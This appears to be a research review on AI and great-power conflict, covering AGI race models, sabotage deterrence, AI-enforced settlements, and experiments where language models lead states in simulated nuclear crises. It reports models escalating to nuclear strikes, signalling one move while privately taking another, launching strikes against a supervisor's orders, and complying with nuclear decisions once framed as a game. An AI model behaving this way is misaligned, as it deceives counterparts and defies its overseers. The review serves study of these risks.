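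The leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of an opponent's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence to escape this. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at the same time. Nobody could rehearse it in realistic conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make this harder by adding decoys and disconnecting its control systems from outside networks. A state that faced a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country, as criminals smuggle drugs.

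Fearon also doubts that brilliant designs would quickly become military power, because people would still have to build the factories, train the units and settle thousands of disputes between people who want different things. He guesses that AI will favour defence in conventional war, because it improves surveillance and targeting, and attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground. He adds that if both sides can break into each other's military networks, neither can be confident that its own systems will work, which may discourage both from starting a conflict.

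This is the best argument against Delaney's fear, because it accounts for the damage war would do as well as the odds of winning. In the example, nuclear weapons make war so destructive that the declining state can wait instead of attacking. But the argument doesn't apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that an early user of AI could seize marginal territory even from a nuclear state. He also accepts that AI may weaken nuclear forces as now arranged, and that states may run new risks as they race to restore them.

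Leaders may not share Fearon's confidence either. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology. A government that wrongly thinks its rival will soon be able to disarm it has the same motive for war as one that is right.

The contributors disagree about whether AGI should come quickly. Kreps thinks a faster and more transparent race could shorten the time in which states misjudge each other. Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, fears that speed will lead companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. The worked example supports slower change, which gives a rising state time to compensate its rival. But the example leaves out the uncertainty that worries Kreps, because its two states know each other's strength throughout.

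### Racing

Competition between countries can be dangerous even if they don't fight. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1. Its speed is its capability minus its precaution. The fastest team wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its level of precaution. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e measures enmity, or how much a team minds another team winning.

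Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses precautions s, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own precautions to just below s − d. Its payoff is then about s − d, compared with (1 − e)s if it stays behind, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore better for it whenever e × s is greater than d, so the leader can't take more precautions than d/e without giving the other team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the winner's precautions are 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance of disaster falls to 50%, and at 0.2 or below it disappears.

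Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding more teams can increase the danger and, to their surprise, that information can too. Suppose two completely hostile teams draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1. If both teams know both capabilities, the average gap is a third, and disaster follows two-thirds of the time. If neither knows even its own capability, each chooses precautions of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. Information can raise the danger because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. It has less reason to take that risk when it doesn't know where either team stands.

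In Fearon's model, information about strength helps rivals reach a bargain. The racing model has no bargain, so rivals learn only how close the race is from the same information. Monitoring a rival's AI programme is therefore safer as part of an agreement to restrain both programmes.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing isn't in the interest of even the likely winner. They start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assume, then change them in two steps. Higher payoffs are better, and only their order matters.

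| | Neither races | One races: racer and other | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter's assumptions | 3 each | 4 and 0 | 2 each |
| After counting more of the risks | 3 each | 4 and 0 | 1 each |
| After doubting that the winner will dominate | 3 each | 3 and 0 | 1 each |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff when both race, because a race leaves less time to deal with three dangers: AI might escape human control, somebody might use it to seize power, or a frightened rival might start a preventive war. Technical work on making AI follow its designers' intentions can address the first danger, but not the other two by itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much AI safety research consists of tests for danger, which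 are of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop.

A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, which lowers the payoff from racing alone. On a hypothetical scale of AI capability, a country at level 30 might overpower one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Long leads are also hard to keep, because rivals can steal a model, learn from its published outputs or sabotage the project.

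The last row supports their case less than they claim. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, as they say, but a country still does as well by racing as by holding back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race. If sanctions cut a lone racer's payoff from 3 to 2, holding back would be better whenever the rival was more than 50% likely to hold back too.

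The argument therefore depends on some way to influence the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think restraint would help, because a country that races gives its opponent a reason to race too. They wrote in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, citing modest government investment, researchers who still moved between countries, and companies that released their models openly. The absence of a race would be a reason to hold back only while it lasted.

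RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* also applies this game to the United States and China, and finds that cooperation becomes possible if both governments decide that the risks of moving fast outweigh the benefits of being first. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation. These models all depend on assumed payoffs, so they can show that cooperation makes sense if leaders fear a disaster enough, but not how much leaders fear one.

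### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different remedy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), suggesting that the threat of preventive attack could stop the race. They call this mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutually assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. In the summary given by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. The rivals could start with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and keep missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. A government that expected such a response would have little reason to make the bid.

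Nuclear deterrence makes attacks too damaging to the attacker, whereas deterrence by sabotage needs attacks on AI projects to be easy and safe enough that rivals would really carry them out. The comparison between the two is misleading in this respect, because the conditions that make the threat of sabotage believable also tempt rivals to attack.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that a threat to attack a rival's AI projects isn't believable. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Each would also probably know too little about the other's progress to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, whereas a nuclear launch or detonation is a visible event.

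Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic, since MAIM might buy time to prepare for dangerous AI. But they don't think it could last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without the huge data centres that make good targets. If developers protect their projects well against hackers and saboteurs, missiles will be the only remaining threat. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system there. The arrangement also requires every important government to believe in it before anyone tests it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM or an unrestrained race would be more likely to cause nuclear war.

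*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on making its AI industry resilient and countering its adversaries' new military capabilities, rather than trying to win the race or slow progress. In bargaining terms, this reduces how much the balance of power shifts when a rival moves ahead, and a country that expects to be able to defend itself later has less reason to attack now.

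### An enforcer that rivals could trust

Preventive war would also lose its purpose if a rising state could make promises it would later have to keep. Somebody would have to detect and punish violations. Brundage thinks inspectors could detect violations involving the most advanced AI by tracking computing power. A chip can perform only a finite number of calculations per second, and a few firms make the best ones. Inspectors could therefore find out what most of a country's chips were doing and reduce the computing power left unaccounted for. Violators might lose access to new chips, be sanctioned or, in extreme cases, face military action.

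Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are doubtful about traditional arms control because civilian and military AI are often identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to be recognisable, for example by running on distinct hardware. Delaney suggests using AI to detect whether leaders are lying about their intentions, or building superintelligence that refuses to help its own country overpower others. Rivals would still need assurance that nobody could retrain that superintelligence.

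A more ambitious idea is to use AI to end the Thucydides trap, the danger of war between a rising power and a declining one. The trap is named after the historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta partly on Sparta's fear of Athenian growth. On this view, AI could end the rivalry of great powers if one state used it to dominate the rest, or if all of them agreed on a settlement and gave AI systems enough military power to enforce it.

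States already enforce agreements between their own citizens. The American states gave control of military power to a federal government, and members of the European Union gave up parts of their sovereignty in exchange for enforced cooperation. Rival great powers have never given a shared authority such powers. They might trust an AI system to enforce agreements between them if its builders could give strong guarantees that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely, which no human institution can guarantee.

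AI systems would have to be able to work out such a settlement, and people would have to trust them with it. Conflicting goals need not prevent a settlement, because both sides would do better with a lottery weighted by their strength than with a war. This does not hold if one side values the other's losses for their own sake.

Verification is the harder problem. Examining a model's internal numbers doesn't show how it will behave, and one side could secretly sabotage a system that both had trained. The verification methods would also need verifying. Supporters reply that the parties need only enough certainty to prefer the settlement to the alternative. Very capable AI systems might provide that certainty by inspecting one another, training a successor together or keeping the successor in joint custody.

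Supporters don't think human distrust would be a great obstacle. They expect that armies and economies will by then depend heavily on AI, and that leaders will hear the case for a settlement from systems they already trust with other vital work. Small early agreements could grow into a comprehensive one, since parties that can agree on everything would have little reason to leave the balance of power open to later challenge. But the settlement would reflect who held power at the time. If the AI systems were loyal to particular leaders, those leaders could permanently divide the world among themselves.

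One objection is that higher stakes could make war more likely before any settlement is reached. Faster change makes promises harder to believe, and a government that can't tolerate the risk of losing may attack while the others are still negotiating. A second objection is that the argument has to show that AI will improve coordination before it lets someone take everything. Supporters concede that they don't know when such settlements would become possible, and that one state might gain a decisive advantage first.

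The claim that partial verification would be enough also looks too optimistic. In the worked example, the rising state gained 2.2 units by breaking its promise, so a moderate penalty could have deterred it. But a state that secretly controlled the enforcer would gain power over everyone, and no one could penalise it. The more military power rivals gave the enforcer, the more certain they would need to be that none of them had tampered with it.

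## Experiments with AI models in simulated crises

Fearon and Delaney asked what leaders would do if AI changed the balance of power. AI may also change the advice those leaders get. Defence ministries are exploring large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to continue text from large amounts of human writing. Researchers have let these models run imaginary countries to find out what they would recommend in a crisis. The model writes out its choice, and a program works out what happens next.

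### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts*, describe a wargame in which five models governed invented nations. The models' options ranged from negotiating a trade agreement to launching a cyberattack or a nuclear strike. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and sometimes used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalating ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare, though most of the models produced some. It also describes a 2025 experiment with 12 newer models, in which models launched nuclear strikes even against a supervisor's orders.

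Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues tested both language models and national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Most later experiments have no human players, so they can't show whether people would have done better. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models in this experiment were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, write only that models can be more aggressive. Both say the models' answers changed with the details of the scenario. The game had no nuclear options, so it can't show whether experts are more reluctant than models to use nuclear weapons.

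### Payne's nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, published the best-known of these experiments in February 2026. He paired GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) against one another as leaders of two nuclear-armed states. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had the better nuclear forces and the other had the larger army, loosely like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

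On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then publicly signalled what it intended to do and privately chose what it would do. The signal and the action did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could react to a move until the next turn.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 options, an idea Payne took from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Another 11 ran from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war. The last ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave every option a number, with 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions.

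The side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points won the game. Every nuclear-level move carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushed it one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident knew the extra escalation was accidental.

No model ever chose a concession. The mildest option any of them chose was a return to starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming", but his scoring rule probably explains some of it. A side that gave way while its opponent held firm lost territory and got nothing in return, whereas real leaders can trade a withdrawal for something they want. The score counted territory but not lives, and the models could see from the game's history how earlier moves had changed the map.

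Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne had prompted the models to consider telling their opponents when an escalation was unintended, but the affected model never did, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. It isn't clear that an explanation would have helped, because an aggressor would have the same reason to claim an accident. Announcements of strength have the same problem in Fearon's theory.

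The models' signals were also unreliable at high levels of conflict, where they mattered most. Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict, but usually went further than it had announced at higher levels. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall, and it went further than it had announced at both low and high levels of conflict.

### Deadlines and closing windows

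Nine of Payne's games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves out wins and losses in games a model played against itself. On Payne's scale, 80 is a major conventional assault, 175 is the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons (those meant for military targets near the fighting) and 450 is the first nuclear strike.

| | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
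|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |

Only GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour much when games had a deadline. It reached 450 or above in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. Claude played as before, but it lost all three deadline games against GPT-5.2 after winning all three open-ended ones. Gemini's average barely changed.

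In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns and was losing to Gemini. Gemini forecast a conventional offensive, but on turn 19 of 20 GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then turned the strikes into an attack on Gemini's cities.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories that came with them. In one deadline scenario, both sides were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that they had to consider all options. Such wording can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also used nuclear weapons in a dispute over mining rights, where the scenario didn't mention them and gave everything to whichever side held more territory on turn 15.

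*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) is a cleaner test because it changed one feature of the game at a time. Four models each played 20 games under each of four conditions. War broke out in 65% of the ordinary games and in all the games that the models knew would last exactly ten periods. The result for games of known length is less damning than it seems, because the peaceful pairs of volunteers in Lacomba's experiments also returned to conflict in their last round.

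In every game between a rising and a declining state, Payne also found models arguing for action before the balance of power shifted. That resembles the motive for preventive war, but Claude was quoting its instructions when it wrote that the opportunity might not come again. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, tested the motive separately. He asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate from 0 to 100 whether to order an invasion, and varied seven facts across 640 versions of five crises. The average rating was 35. Strong domestic support raised it by 26 points and a high chance of victory by 23, but a closing window of opportunity made a statistically significant difference in only two of the five crises. The window had somewhat more effect on the ratings of larger models. The evidence that models favour preventive war without being prompted to is therefore weak.

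### What the 95% and the 25% refer to

Press accounts of Payne's study contradict one another about what the AI models did in 95% of the simulated crises. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that they threatened nuclear strikes. According to a *New Scientist* report quoted on Slashdot, a technology news site, they used at least one tactical nuclear weapon.

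In Payne's paper, both sides at least signalled nuclear action in 20 of the 21 games (95%), and at least one side reached 450 or above in 20 of the 21. In the one game where neither side reached 450, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither copy went beyond a nuclear signal.

But Payne's count of games that reached 450 or above may include some without a nuclear strike, because the options at 850 and 950 are threats to destroy cities. He says that states made such threats three times without anyone having used a nuclear weapon. At most three of the 20 games could therefore have been counted for threats alone, so there was a nuclear strike in at least 17 of the 21 games, or 81%. Some of these strikes may have been accidents, because Payne counts the level an action reached even if the model had chosen a lower one.

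The share is lower for individual players than for games. Claude reached 450 or above in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident, and Gemini chose it once.

The second disagreement is about how often nuclear weapons made an opponent back down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) puts this at 25%. *Shall we play a game*, Payne's essay for his university, King's College London, gives the same figure for tactical nuclear use. In the paper, however, the 25% covers 268 nuclear-level moves of every kind, including mere signals. Opponents de-escalated 18% of the time after moves at 450 or above.

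An appendix gives an even lower figure of 4 in 28, or 14%. Payne doesn't explain the difference, though one more case would raise the appendix figure to 18%. The figure for nuclear use is therefore 18% or slightly less, based on very few cases. It also excludes any strike that won the game immediately, because the loser had no next turn in which to back down.

### The same questions, asked five times

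Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the AI company Scale AI used short, repeatable questions instead of long games. Their benchmark, a standard set of test questions, came out in August 2026. Two scholars of international relations wrote its 151 scenarios. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by varying which country had to decide and adding sentences to the text. They asked each of eight American and Chinese models every question five times, shuffling the possible answers, and collected about 380,000 responses.

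The questions about escalation offered five answers: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, and using nuclear force. Other questions asked whether to join an arms-control agreement, how strongly to act against another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons.

| Subject | Scenarios | Most forceful answer | Range across the eight models | Questions on which all five runs agreed |
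|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 76 | Threaten or use nuclear force | 8% to 23% | 43% |
| Arms control | 25 | Refuse to cooperate | 41% to 72% | 65% |
| Another country's nuclear programme | 25 | Intervene strongly | Under 1% to 9% | 63% |
| Building nuclear weapons | 25 | Build them | 0% to 1% | 99% |

Nearly all the nuclear answers were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never chose it. Part of the difference from Payne's result comes from counting games rather than single answers. The two sides in one of Payne's games made about 31 choices in total. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of a nuclear strike, nearly half of all games would contain at least one. Each escalation in Payne's games could also provoke the next, which can't happen when a model answers a single question.

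The models' answers were also inconsistent. On 24% of the escalation questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek, one of the two models that chose nuclear options most often, was the least consistent. Of its nuclear answers, 78% were to questions that it sometimes gave a non-nuclear answer. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, yet it chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, although it also recommended no escalation more than any other model did.

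The models almost always advised countries against building nuclear weapons, even South Korea and Ukraine, which have nuclear-armed neighbours. Their support for arms control was much weaker. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate about 70% of the time, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated more than half the time.

The refusals may be due more to the yes-or-no format than to the models. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and each time proposed conditional cooperation. Countries negotiate arms control largely by setting conditions, such as inspections, so the original question left out the most realistic answer.

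The choice of country had a large effect on escalation. Models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. These differences may reflect countries' actual policies rather than prejudice. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and a quarter of the sampled answers for China referred to its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

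Framing had a smaller effect. The researchers added one sentence saying that the country's survival was at stake and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These additions increased the share of nuclear answers by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, while the other five models' answers did not change significantly. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's answers changed significantly.

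### Runs in which models kept the peace

In September 2026, League and Dawson described their own wargame in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. They had read Rivera's and Payne's results and expected escalation. Their AI players led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, and could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list.

In the first set-up, the players chose their own aims. They staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

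League and Dawson suggest that escalation depends on the aims a game sets, not on the character of the models. They present this only as a hypothesis because they ran each set-up only a few times. Even if half of all games in a set-up ended in nuclear war, three games in a row would avoid it one time in eight. A researcher would need about 90 games of each set-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one where 50% of games end in nuclear war and one where 30% do.

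More games would not be enough if each game changed several things at once. League and Dawson's games differed from Payne's in both the aims and the freedom to write any move, and they say they don't know which difference mattered. Repeating games with one model also repeats its biases, which they compare to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

### Training text, objectives or menus

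The rival explanation is the models' training data. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that training text is full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy, and contains much less about how crises calm down. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford, who worked with Rivera, suspects the same. According to The Decoder, she told Politico that "it's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation."

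*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) comes closest to testing this. In its game, only one country has nuclear weapons, and using them wins at once. Models faced the same situation at the tenth round, and only the language in which they reasoned changed. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Since the rules and the aim were the same, the difference must come from something the models had learned. Japanese writing about nuclear war may be one source, but the later stages of training, in which developers reward some answers over others, could also have different effects in different languages.

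The near-unanimous advice against building nuclear weapons is some evidence against the idea that the body of text is warlike in general. It could still be warlike about crises in particular, since writing on nuclear crises focuses on threats, while writing on the spread of nuclear weapons mostly treats it as something to prevent.

Several experiments provide more direct evidence that objectives and rules matter, because they changed them while keeping the models the same. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* found that adding players raised the frequency of war from 65% to 81%, and that allowing communication made restraint easier. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) used a game about Greenland's sovereignty. When the instructions encouraged coercion, the share of escalating actions rose from 11% to 29%, and even the safest model became more aggressive.

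*Age of LLM* (2026) reports 54 matches of a strategy game in which AI models were instructed to pursue victory. Of the matches played under the later rules, 78% turned into a rush for a nuclear weapon. Only one side launched in these attacks, which the paper attributes largely to a rule that kept launches secret and simultaneous. Every match included the instruction to win, so the paper can't show how much that instruction contributed.

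Models differ under identical rules. Across the four conditions of *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, GPT-5 went to war in 96% of its games. Another model went to war in only 30% of the games with extra players, but it too went to war in every game where it knew when the game would end. A game's rules can evidently override differences between models that are large under other conditions.

A third explanation is the menu of answers. A list that offers a nuclear strike every turn repeatedly reminds the model of that option, and it may leave out a private message or a request for more information. The test by Jensen and colleagues suggests that the menu matters more for arms control than for escalation. Models rejected the listed answers in 19% of the escalation responses, and across all four subjects most of the alternatives they gave resembled listed ones. League and Dawson's players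 also used nuclear weapons without a menu once Red had its orders.

The evidence so far therefore suggests that objectives and rules have the most influence on how far models escalate, and that training affects how each model responds to them. These explanations could also work together, if an instruction to win leads a model to draw on the more warlike material in its training data. A proper test would run the same crisis with and without a fixed aim, with and without a menu of actions, and with one model before and after extra training on crises that ended peacefully. None of these experiments covers all eight combinations.

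### Advice to real governments

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* objects that these games give AI a role it doesn't have in reality. The American defence authorisation act for the 2025 fiscal year calls for people to stay in control of nuclear decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in late 2024 that AI should never have authority to launch. Payne agrees that nobody proposes handing such decisions to language models. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that AI's main effect comes earlier, when it helps people think about escalation and bargaining. The games are therefore useful to governments mainly for what they reveal about models as advisers.

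Simulated crises can expose faults in an AI model before anyone relies on its advice. A ministry that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended simulations would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Real crises often come with ultimatums, and the ministry could have been in the middle of one before it discovered that the model becomes less cautious under a deadline.

The games also show how much the person who writes the question can influence the advice. An official who asks how to settle a dispute on his country's terms may get much more dangerous advice than one who asks what to do about it. The reasons a model gives won't always reveal this. In the Greenland game, some models used the language of law and international norms to recommend coercion, which a check for false statements would not catch. A model's refusal to discuss nuclear strikes isn't a dependable safeguard either.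 In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, several models refused when asked directly but took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

Another problem arises when a model gives different answers to the same question. Suppose it recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. If five officials each ask it once, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them will get that recommendation. Each official may mistake a chance result for the answer the model usually gives. Asking the question many times and reporting how often each answer came up would reduce this danger with little extra effort.

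The models are harder to use as stand-ins for human leaders. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had models play through a simulated race to develop AI, after first checking that they could recall the rules and work out the result of a move. Without such a check, a researcher can mistake a model's confusion about the game for strategy. Even with the check, the models followed no common policy, and the paper warns against substituting their choices for those of human participants.

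None of these results can be used to estimate the probability of war, because the researchers chose the crises, the scoring and the instructions. They also did not test how leaders would respond to the models' recommendations. A president might ignore a recommendation to make a nuclear threat, or might give it more weight because a general in the room recommended the same thing. To measure how a model's advice affects decisions, researchers would have to give experienced officials the same crisis with and without that advice and compare what they decide.

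## Experiments on cooperation, agreement and persuasion

The simulated crises gave AI models territory to win and few ways to gain by agreeing. In other experiments, models play games where each player gains by cheating but all do better if everyone cooperates. In a third group, people use AI to find agreement, give it tasks they could cheat on, or argue with it.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

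This report earlier described the race to AGI as a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (cheat). The table gives one player's points.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Two selfish players who meet once both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3.

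Repetition changes this because the victim can retaliate. Suppose the opponent plays "grim trigger", cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the match. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, a match averages ten rounds. A player who always cooperates earns about 30 points, while one who always defects earns 5 points once and then 1 point in each of the other nine rounds, or 14 in all. Always cooperating earns more than always defecting if the chance of ending is below 50%, and less if it is above. At 25%, cooperating earns 12 points and defecting earns 8, while at 75% they earn 4 and 5.3.

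Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, used these payoffs and three probabilities in seven tournaments between AI models and fixed strategies such as grim trigger. The models were told the chance that a match would end. They made nearly 32,000 decisions. Each tournament had five phases, and the higher a player scored in one phase, the more copies of it played in the next.

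| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

In the 75% tournament, Gemini grew from 2 of the 24 players to 16, while GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so luck may have affected who survived. Luck is less likely to explain why Gemini cooperated when doing so was advantageous and stopped almost completely when it wasn't. In a final tournament, which also included Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, all three models cooperated more than 92% of the time.

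GPT-4 was less forgiving in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). After its opponent defected in the first of ten rounds, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even though the opponent cooperated in the other nine. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance how the opponent would play, it defected in every round. That is a selfish player's best choice in a game with a known end, but the pair earns fewer points in total. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the researchers mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. A similar reminder might have helped in Payne's crisis games, where models treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate.

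Akata and colleagues also tested a game in which two players must pick the same option but prefer different ones. People often solve it by taking turns. GPT-4 could predict from the fifth round that its opponent was alternating, yet it kept choosing its own preferred option. When the researchers asked it to predict the opponent's move before choosing, it began to take turns. When 195 people then played against GPT-4, they coordinated more successfully with the version that predicted first, and mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also rose slightly.

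### Do better reasoners cooperate less?

Since late 2024, developers have sold "reasoning" models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that more reasoning led to less cooperation. They used a public goods game, in which four players can put points into a pot that is doubled and split equally among them. A player who puts in 100 points gets back only 50, while the other three get 50 each.

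GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered immediately, but in 33% when it first worked through 15 steps. A similar gap appeared between ordinary and reasoning models from the same company. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 contributed in 20% of trials. Gemini 2.0 Flash always contributed, while its reasoning version did so in 2% of trials. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate fell much less with reasoning, from 99% to 93%, and DeepSeek's ordinary model contributed in only 23% of trials.

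Li and Shirado then had groups of four play ten rounds. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. The contest models showed the same pattern for fighters.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had AI models play a game in which each of seven players received 20 tokens a round to contribute or keep. Each round, players could choose to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. People in a similar earlier experiment contributed 18.3 tokens on average. Llama 3.3 contributed 18.7 and the other ordinary models about 14 or 15, while OpenAI's reasoning models contributed between 5 and 13. The cooperative models kept order differently from people. Llama gave about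 17 rewards for every punishment, whereas people gave about five punishments for every three rewards.

Much of the difference between reasoning and ordinary models has disappeared in newer models, because the ordinary ones now defect too. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four dilemmas, each played once. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a small Qwen model defected almost every time, and Gemini did so whether or not its reasoning was switched on. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated in about half its choices, except in the public goods game, where it mostly kept its money. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers now train even ordinary models on text produced by reasoning models.

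The instructions probably also matter. Tewolde's team told every model to maximise its own points, while Guzman Piedrahita's team gave its models no goal. A model that defected in a one-off game under Tewolde's instruction was therefore doing what the researchers asked. But GPT-4o received the same instruction, so the newer models seem to follow it more consistently.

More thought should help when restraint also serves a player's own interest. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, is an example. Under the rules described in *Theory of Scene* (2026), a lake holds up to 100 units of fish. In each of 12 rounds, every player privately decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. The stock collapses if it falls below 5.

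Players who together catch 50 units a round can do so indefinitely, and take 600 units over the game. If they try to catch 60, the stock recovers only to 80 after the first round and 40 after the second, and the third round empties the lake, leaving them with a total catch of 160 units. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original study kept the resource going, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term effects of their catch.

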